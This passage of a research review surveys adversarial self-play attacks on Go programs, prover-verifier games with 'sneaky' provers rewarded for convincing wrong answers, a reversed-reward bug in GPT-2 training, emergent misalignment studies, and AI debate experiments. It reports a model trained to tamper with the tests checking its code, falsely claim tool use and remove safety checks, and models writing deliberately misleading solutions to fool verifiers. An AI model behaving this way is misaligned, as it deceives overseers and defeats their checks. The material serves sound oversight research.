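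The advantage of a learning critic was clearer in programming, where the critic proposed tests that the generator's code might fail. Over three rounds, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a learning critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the model solved 91.5% before training, 92.1% after training with the fixed critic and 93.3% after training with the learning critic.

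In the random-validator run, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts on the biographies with random ones. The players' rewards were still exactly opposed, but the generator was slightly less accurate after training than before.

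## Self-play under fixed rules, and attacks on the players it produces

When the rules of a board game decide the winner, the result is never wrong. If the designers want only wins under those rules, any weakness in a trained player must come from its training. Attacks on Go programs have shown that such weaknesses can be severe even in players far stronger than any human.

### How self-play trains a player

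AlphaZero's network estimates who will win and gives a probability for each possible next move. Before each move, a search explores many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. The search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities to resemble the search's choices. The better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

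*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that programs learn faster through self-play than from a database of games. One reason is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the examples progress from easy to hard.

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In one, each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. A program that trains only against its current self may instead cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock would learn to choose paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but a new opponent could easily beat any of them.

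*GARIP* (2026) measured this by freezing players trained with plain self-play and training a new opponent against each one. In Connect Four, the new opponent won 79% of games, and longer self-play didn't lower that rate. In a game where strategies don't form such cycles, the new opponent's win rate fell from 52% after 250 rounds of self-play to 28% after 1,000. The paper's remedy ties the player to a running average of its earlier versions, which helped in the games where plain self-play had cycled through strategies.

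*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style players with exact solutions to two small games, Connect Four and Chomp. The players were strong but kept failing in positions where only an exact sequence of moves would preserve a win. Training them on information from the exact solutions greatly reduced these failures. Nobody can compute an exact solution for Go, so researchers have to look for weaknesses in Go programs by attacking them.

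### Training an opponent against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers could run its network on any position but didn't use its weights.

They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its search was like AlphaZero's except in how it predicted the opponent's moves. AlphaZero's search predicts them with AlphaZero's own network, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network, so it could exploit KataGo's particular mistakes.

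An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. They then increased how much KataGo searched. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

The result is an approximate best response to KataGo, so a high win rate for the adversary shows that KataGo is far from equilibrium.

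### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary fenced off one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

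People and computers score Go differently. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones cannot survive and remove them before counting. KataGo's games use a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a program scores the board automatically. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no opposing stones. The program removes a player's hopeless stones only from areas the opponent has already made completely secure.

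Suppose Black holds a 40-point corner, and the rest of the 361-point board contains 30 White stones, 10 scattered Black stones and 281 empty points. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second. Two human players would remove the 10 Black stones and count everything outside the corner for White, who would win by 327.5 points to 40. Under the computer rules, the 10 stones stay on the board and count for Black. If the empty points all touch both colours, they count for nobody, and Black wins by 50 points to 36.5.

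If the standard is Go as people play it, the judge gave the win to the wrong player. But KataGo's training also fell short by the judge's own rules, because KataGo could have avoided the loss by playing on and capturing the stray stones. It had trained under many rule sets, with the current rules as an input to its network, and this rule set was at least as common in training as any other. Some people suggested that KataGo passed early because its designers had set it up to play like a human, but Wang and colleagues rejected this explanation because they had turned off the optional features for human-like play.

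More training under the computer rules could therefore fix the behaviour, because KataGo loses reward whenever it passes too soon. It would learn to play out captures that most people consider pointless. To make a program finish games as people do, designers would have to change the scoring instead.

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem without further training by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when passing couldn't affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. KataGo was almost as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against its unmodified version when neither used search.

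### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the modified KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence.

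The adversary is not a good Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. Some researchers had expected such loops, like those in rock-paper-scissors, to become rare among very strong players.

Losing a large group is disastrous under either scoring method, so the judge did not err in these games. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, KataGo's average reward over the 1,000 games was −0.946. Neither player has a built-in advantage when the two alternate colours, so an equilibrium strategy would have averaged at least 0.

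Rewards help distinguish incomplete training from a faulty judge. KataGo lost reward because of its blunder, so training would correct the error if the right positions came up often enough. A player that exploits a faulty judge gains reward, so further training reinforces the behaviour.

Self-play may have missed the problem because both sides shared it. A copy of KataGo that misjudges rings is unlikely to set up an attack on one, so its opponent can make the same mistake without being punished. The game's result is then correct but contains no information about the mistake.

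Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People adapted the attack more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones, enough of an advantage to make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

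The problem also affects a private program. Wang and colleagues describe a separate attack by Timbers and colleagues on a private replica of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from them, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo with 4,096 visits.

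Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was the KataGo developer's own defence, in versions from December 2023 and May 2024. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

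The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes a board mainly by combining information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimated that it played as well as top humans when given 32,768 visits.

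Ring attacks still worked against all three defences, including both of the KataGo versions with the developer's own:

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **KataGo after nine rounds** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% |

The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position or the stones inside them. People found the differences subtle and the new rings no harder to defend against, but the programs didn't apply what they had learned from one kind of ring to the next.

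Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule prohibited.

The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. One new adversary was trained with less than 5% of the compute used for the nine-round program. It won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggested finding ways to generate many different attacks with less compute, and training against a varied population of opponents.

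The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks aren't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation, because an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may discourage exploration. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of deep learning in general, since every program they tested used both.

### Language models that play games

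Researchers also train language models on games in the hope of making them better at other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards), and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. One model plays both sides, with an instruction specifying its role. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and the game program gives 1 to the winner, −1 to the loser and 0 to each side for a draw.

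Training increases the probability of the text that led to a reward. But winning is easier in some roles than in others, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtract it from the reward the player receives. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 70% of games and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A single average for both roles would always be zero, because the two players' rewards cancel out.

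Without the separate averages, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The rules and the opposed rewards were the same in both cases, so the learning method caused this failure.

The full method improved scores on eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. The table compares it with ordinary training on 25,000 game records produced by a larger model.

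| | Before training | Trained on game records | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Base** | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base** | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains were much smaller for the last two models, which had already had more training after learning to predict text. Part of the improvement in the first two may therefore be a general benefit of practising step-by-step answers.

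To test the value of an improving opponent, Liu and colleagues also trained models against three fixed opponents. Training against random moves collapsed, while models trained against either of two existing language models improved early and then levelled off. Against one of these, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, the model won only 51% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

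The learner's rising win rate against Gemini, a fixed opponent, could mean that the learner was exploiting Gemini's habits, as Liu and colleagues interpret it, or only that it was getting better at the games. The stronger evidence for exploitation is that models trained against fixed opponents gained less on the reasoning tests.

They also used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for particular kinds of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics answers. Late in training, 72% of the games and 71% of the answers included working through separate cases. Expected value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the answers, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for them. These counts are consistent with habits carrying over from games to mathematics, but they can't show on their own that the habits caused the higher scores.

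Training against an improving opponent doesn't always help. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared training with and without competition. Competition initially seemed to improve robustness to adversarial cases by about 29%, but that result came from only 18 cases and disappeared with more data. Blinded comparisons of the two models split 28 to 29, and a pilot with a stronger opponent split 32 to 32. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

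### When a model writes the rules

Three games offer limited variety, and writing new ones by hand takes time. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent two-player games and write their code. People wrote the parts of the code that assign rewards and keep hidden cards hidden, and the model couldn't change them. The model wrote the parts specific to each game, such as the rules for which moves are legal and who has won.

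This guarantees that one player's reward is the negative of the other's, but the wrong player can still get the positive reward, because the machine-written part decides who has won. For example, a model could write rules under which three in a row wins, but code that awards the win to the other player. The players would then learn to avoid three in a row, contrary to the rules they had read.

Li and colleagues tested whether their checks would catch such faults by running them on 30 faulty versions of the original three games. Three of these versions had the winner and loser reversed but still finished normally, rejected illegal moves and produced rewards that added up to zero, so they passed every test that examined only the game itself. The only check that caught them compared the game with a second implementation, which a different language model had written from the same description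 without seeing the first. Together, the checks caught all 30 faulty versions.

It matters that the second model can't see the first one's code. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites earlier research on software tests written by language models, in which tests written after the code tended to copy its mistakes and caught 14% of faults, while independently written tests caught 25%. Independent versions can still share a misreading of the description, and comparing them won't reveal it.

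To look for mistakes of this kind, Li and colleagues read the descriptions and code of ten accepted games themselves. In eight, the code matched the description exactly. In another, the code added a rule for ending the game when a player had no legal move, a case the description had left open. In the last, the code rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. The players saw the rounded scores during the game, so they could still learn to play well under the coded rules. Such a small departure probably matters little for training general reasoning.

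*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested machine-written code for 38 known games, written only from their Wikipedia descriptions. All 38 programs passed tests of whether moves were legal, whether games ended, and whether payoffs in symmetric games treated the two seats equally. The last test can't confirm that the right player wins, because a program that reversed every winner would also pass it.

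Li and colleagues ended up with 26 new games, which they expanded into hundreds of variants by changing the rules, board sizes and symbols. They first trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one playing these games, then trained it further through self-play. Each variant came up too few times for its own running average to be reliable, so they combined recent results from the same game with a prediction based on its rules and size.

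On 13 reasoning tests, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 45.5% to 62.5% by imitating a stronger model, and then to 64.9% through self-play. With only SPIRAL's three games and its method of averaging, the scores were 60.6% after imitation and 62.5% after self-play. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitation. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 percentage points.

Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, while keeping the number of recorded games constant, raised the average score after imitation from 59.1% to 63.5%. But games weren't always the best material to imitate. Mistral-Nemo reached 53.7% by imitating solutions to ordinary reasoning problems and 47.9% by imitating game play.

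### When a model scores the answers

Most requests to a language model have no rules that determine whether an answer wins. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) set up a game without such rules. One model writes requests as the Challenger and answers them as the Solver. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores each answer. The Solver is trained to raise the score and the Challenger to lower it.

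The Challenger can lower the score by writing a request that is difficult but useful, or one that is impossible or meaningless. After 1,000 rounds, one of its requests was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. Kuba and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which discouraged pure gibberish, but play still sometimes degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in the programming language Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful.

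They then added a second score. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with points for a clear request and a helpful answer. Both players receive this rating on top of their other rewards, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Suppose a sensible request leads to a reward-model score of 3 and a quality rating of 5, while a nonsensical one leads to 1 for each. In the zero-sum version, the Challenger gets −3 for the sensible request and −1 for the nonsensical one, so training pushes it toward nonsense. Adding the quality rating changes these rewards to 2 and 0, which favors the sensible request. The change works because both players are now rewarded for good exchanges, but they are also both rewarded for any exchange that the frozen copy overrates.

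Kuba and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. Because ties counted separately, a win rate of about 33% would mean no improvement. The zero-sum version won 40.1% of comparisons and the version with quality ratings won 40.6%, close to the 40.9% for ordinary training on a dataset of requests. The quality ratings made more difference when training started from the model that had already had this ordinary training. The zero-sum version then fell to 40.0%, while the version with quality ratings reached 43.1%, although it did worse on some kinds of request.

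The choice of reward model also mattered. Rising rewards during training didn't translate into better results on the final test with the reward model that had led to the Python answers, but they did with another. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that self-play can also exploit models that grade answers for correctness. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that when answers can't be checked, the quality of the reward model's judgement limits how good the trained model can become.

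## Experiments that reverse the standard itself

Debate rewards a player for winning, even when the player defends a false answer or a prompt tells it to mislead the judge. A few experiments have instead rewarded the opposite of what people want. In some, researchers trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions so that a second model could learn to catch them. In another, a programming error at OpenAI reversed a reward.

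### A prover that always argues for "yes"

In a prover-verifier game, a capable model called the prover sends a message about a problem to a weaker model called the verifier, which decides the answer. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The two losses are therefore identical when the correct answer is yes and opposed when it is no.

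This prover's reward depends only on the verifier's output, so the prover is not rewarded for falsehood itself. Only the verifier's loss requires the correct answer.

In one test, each image was a 10-by-10 grid containing a small plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. It could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept improving the prover, then searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. It still accepted every true case and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. A second verifier had trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer. It rejected none of the false cases, because it had never needed to check a message. (The tables call these rejection figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every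 true case can't have a precision of zero. The captions call them specificity, which fits.)

The order of play also matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, it does best by sending messages that contain no information about the answer. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the particular problem, every equilibrium gives a reliable way of checking proofs.

### Rewards for convincing wrong solutions

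Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, added a role that is rewarded for falsehood. One prover model played two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did so. They used language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In their main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

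The prover writes several solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores each one for how convincing it is. The training program subtracts the average score from each score. Any solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. For a solution above the average, the sign of the reward depends on the prover's role and on whether the final answer matches the answer key. The table shows the rewards for a solution that scores 0.8 above the average.

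| | Answer matches the key | Answer doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful role** | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Sneaky role** | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The two roles have opposite rewards for correctness, but both still require a convincing solution. If the designers had reversed that requirement too, the sneaky prover could have earned reward with obvious nonsense, and the verifier would have learned little from it.

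A sneaky solution from late in training shows what the rule produced. In the problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon and costs $50 a gallon. The solution is orderly and correct until it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four gallons instead of three, so the answer comes out as $100 each instead of $75.

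### Why the sneaky role needs an answer key

Two solutions to a problem can get the same score from the verifier even though one ends in 36 and the other in 38. The sneaky prover should get a positive reward for the wrong solution and a negative reward for the right one, but the score doesn't distinguish them, so someone has to supply the correct answer or a way of finding it. If 36 is correct but the answer key lists 38, the sneaky prover is rewarded for arguing convincingly for the correct answer. This may have happened occasionally, because Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to their dataset and acknowledged that some of the labels could be wrong.

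The verifier's judgment can't replace the answer key, because the sneaky prover would then have to write solutions that the verifier both accepted and rejected.

A prover can usually give a wrong answer by guessing, because a mathematics problem has one correct answer and countless incorrect ones. But the training program still needs the answer key to tell that the guess was wrong, and a prover can reliably avoid the correct answer only if it has that answer. On a yes-or-no question, for example, you could find the correct answer by reversing the response of a prover that is always wrong. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave their sneaky model the correct answer so that it wouldn't have to solve the problem first.

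Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover with the verifier's score alone, regardless of correctness. In early rounds, the prover eventually found mistakes that convinced the verifier, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. After several rounds, its accuracy stayed above that threshold for 8,000 training steps against some of the medium-sized verifiers. Unlike this reward, the sneaky reward favours wrong answers even when the verifier is good, although the prover can't make them convincing if the verifier is good enough.

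### Effects on verifiers and human readers

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training separate sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful prover. The sneaky provers needed more training steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against those from any round after the initial one. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. These tests covered only a few kinds of attack.

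The verifier also has to be the right size. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

Even with correct labels, a verifier can score well by recognising each role's style instead of checking correctness, because helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong. Late in the first round, a very small network could tell the two roles' solutions apart almost perfectly. By the last round it did little better than chance, so the verifier had to rely on something other than style. Under another reward rule, which gave a fixed penalty for any solution with the wrong kind of answer, the two styles stayed easy to distinguish and the verifier's robustness didn't rise consistently.

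In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. Training a prover only for correct answers had made its solutions harder to check. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check over the rounds, and by the end people judged them about as accurately as those from the original model, which solved fewer problems.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports that people's accuracy in judging them fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with 10 people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline, although practice would have improved their accuracy.

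Training for clearer solutions reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee give the helpful prover's accuracy on these problems as about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To fix this, they trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the earlier method reached 22.3%. They acknowledge that the earlier method may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the new solutions easier to check.

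### The reversed reward in GPT-2 training

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Human raters saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained GPT-2 to get high scores from it.

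The raters judged only the tone, so the researchers used a second term to keep the text coherent. This was a penalty for drifting from the original model, which wrote normal English. The total reward was

R = rating − β × drift,

where drift is the logarithm of how much more likely the text is under the trained model than under the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the researchers left out the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model wrote strings of words such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The score rated this gibberish 99.97% likely to be positive.

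A bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. This is probably because reversing the whole of R in their equation turns the penalty for drift into a bonus. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the penalty was reversed twice and still discouraged drift. As a result, GPT-2 trained for the lowest ratings while staying close to normal English.

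Some invented numbers show the difference:

| | Cheerful prose | Offensive prose | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating** | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Drift penalty** | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| **Intended reward** | 1 | −3 | −20 |
| **Whole reward reversed** | −1 | 3 | 20 |
| **Only the rating reversed** | −3 | 1 | −20 |

With the whole reward reversed, gibberish does best. With only the rating reversed, the best text is fluent and offensive.

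The raters' instructions were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore learned to give such text very low scores, which became the highest rewards when the sign was reversed. GPT-2 soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. In a parallel task, the raters chose the most vivid description and were told to count only physical details. The same bug in that task would probably have produced dull, abstract prose.

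According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

### What models learn from a wrong or reversed reward

The answer key and the raters' instructions determined what the reversed rewards favoured. But a model's behaviour after training also depends on what it learned before, and two lines of recent research show how far that behaviour can differ from what the reward favours.

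In the first, models improved even when their rewards were random or incorrect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatically checked answers, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that this family of models also improved substantially with incorrect rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

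One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) built a new test that the models couldn't have memorised, and only correct rewards led to consistent gains on it. Another possibility is that the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has, whatever the rewards are. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, partly because other models have also shown some gains. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement came from somewhere else. A reversed reward may likewise fail to produce the reversed behaviour.

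The second line of research found the opposite problem, in which a narrow reversed reward led to bad behaviour far outside the training task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini on requests for code or for health, legal or car advice. An AI grader gave higher rewards for less accurate advice or less secure code. Like the sneaky prover's reward, this reward depended on the standard it reversed, because the grader had to recognise accurate advice to penalise it.

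The researchers then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, without rewarding their answers. Many of the models trained on bad advice or insecure code gave some answers that were malicious or encouraged crime. Models trained with the grader's preferences reversed did not. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. One run, on health advice, collapsed without learning the task and did not show the effect.

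The grader had rewarded only bad advice and insecure code, never malice towards people. Wang and colleagues suggest that training activated a kind of character the model had already learned from its earlier training text. Some models' written reasoning mentioned personas such as "AntiGPT". In related experiments on GPT-4o, the researchers found an internal feature associated with toxic characters, and strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers. If this explanation is right, the broader behaviour still drew on human ideas of good and bad conduct, but the model had learned them before the grader was involved and could then act on them without a judge.

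Exploiting a faulty judge had a different effect from training on a reversed one. Another version of o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests that checked its code, and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. It gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but it was more likely to pretend it had used tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

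The broader misbehaviour was also easy to reverse in at least one case. After training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, training it on 200 harmless answers was enough to bring its score on the 44 questions back to zero, although some other measures of bad behaviour took much longer to recover.

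## Debates before human and AI judges without training

Researchers can keep the debaters the same and change the judge instead of reversing a reward. If similar arguments make one judge more accurate and another less accurate, the difference is probably due to the judge. In the experiments below, the debaters are people or language models instructed to argue for an answer, and they aren't trained on the verdicts.

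### Debaters who have read the story

The early experiments used questions that each had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers who knew the story argue for each answer. The judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. Quotations chosen by the writers made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not clearly help further. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the writers added counter-arguments and the judges had five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% with both rounds of arguments, not a significant difference.

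Those judges could look at the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from their judges, who saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

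When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was worse than people at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 60% when a person did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. As before, the debaters had read the story but the judges had not.

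| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human judges** | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| **AI judges** | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also gave identical debates to three AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the debaters were weak or strong.

These judges had little information without the story, so a few genuine quotations could help them a lot. A program marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these marks, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

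*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models served as judges. The table shows the results on text questions without a hidden article, in subjects such as mathematics and science.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
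|---|---|
| **Gemma 7B (the weakest)** | Lower |
| **GPT-3.5** | Higher |
| **Gemini Pro 1.0** | No significant difference |
| **Gemini Pro 1.5** | Lower |

The researchers suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn from the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself that knew no more than it did.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. In ordinary use, an AI system would usually give the answer it considers right, and a person could do well by accepting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, let people question GPT-3.5 and read one short argument for each answer. These people were right 73% of the time, while GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. In another experiment, with GPT-4, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their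 own research online, even when those answers were wrong.

### What people believed before the debate

Carro and colleagues (2026) recorded what judges believed before they saw any arguments. The study divided 507 human participants among five conditions, and its questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, then between two specific ones. In one example, the general statements were that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. In the main debate condition, the participant read a debate about the specific statements and chose again. Both debaters were copies of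 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three statements of up to 100 words. The debaters didn't know what the participant believed.

| | Participants | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate, correct general belief** | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| **Debate, mistaken general belief** | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| **Debate, everyone** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Consultancy, everyone** | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

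After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100 compared with 58 to 68.

The debate group started below 50% because people with a mistaken general belief tended to choose the false statement that fitted it. After the debates, 53 of the 92 were right. If they had all guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The evidence that debate corrected mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people reliable judges. The debate group also had more room to improve than the consultancy group, which started about 10 points higher.

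The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. One statement they counted as true was that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ, so a well-informed participant could have ended up in the group with mistaken beliefs.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. The correction may carry over to related questions, but this sample is too small to tell.

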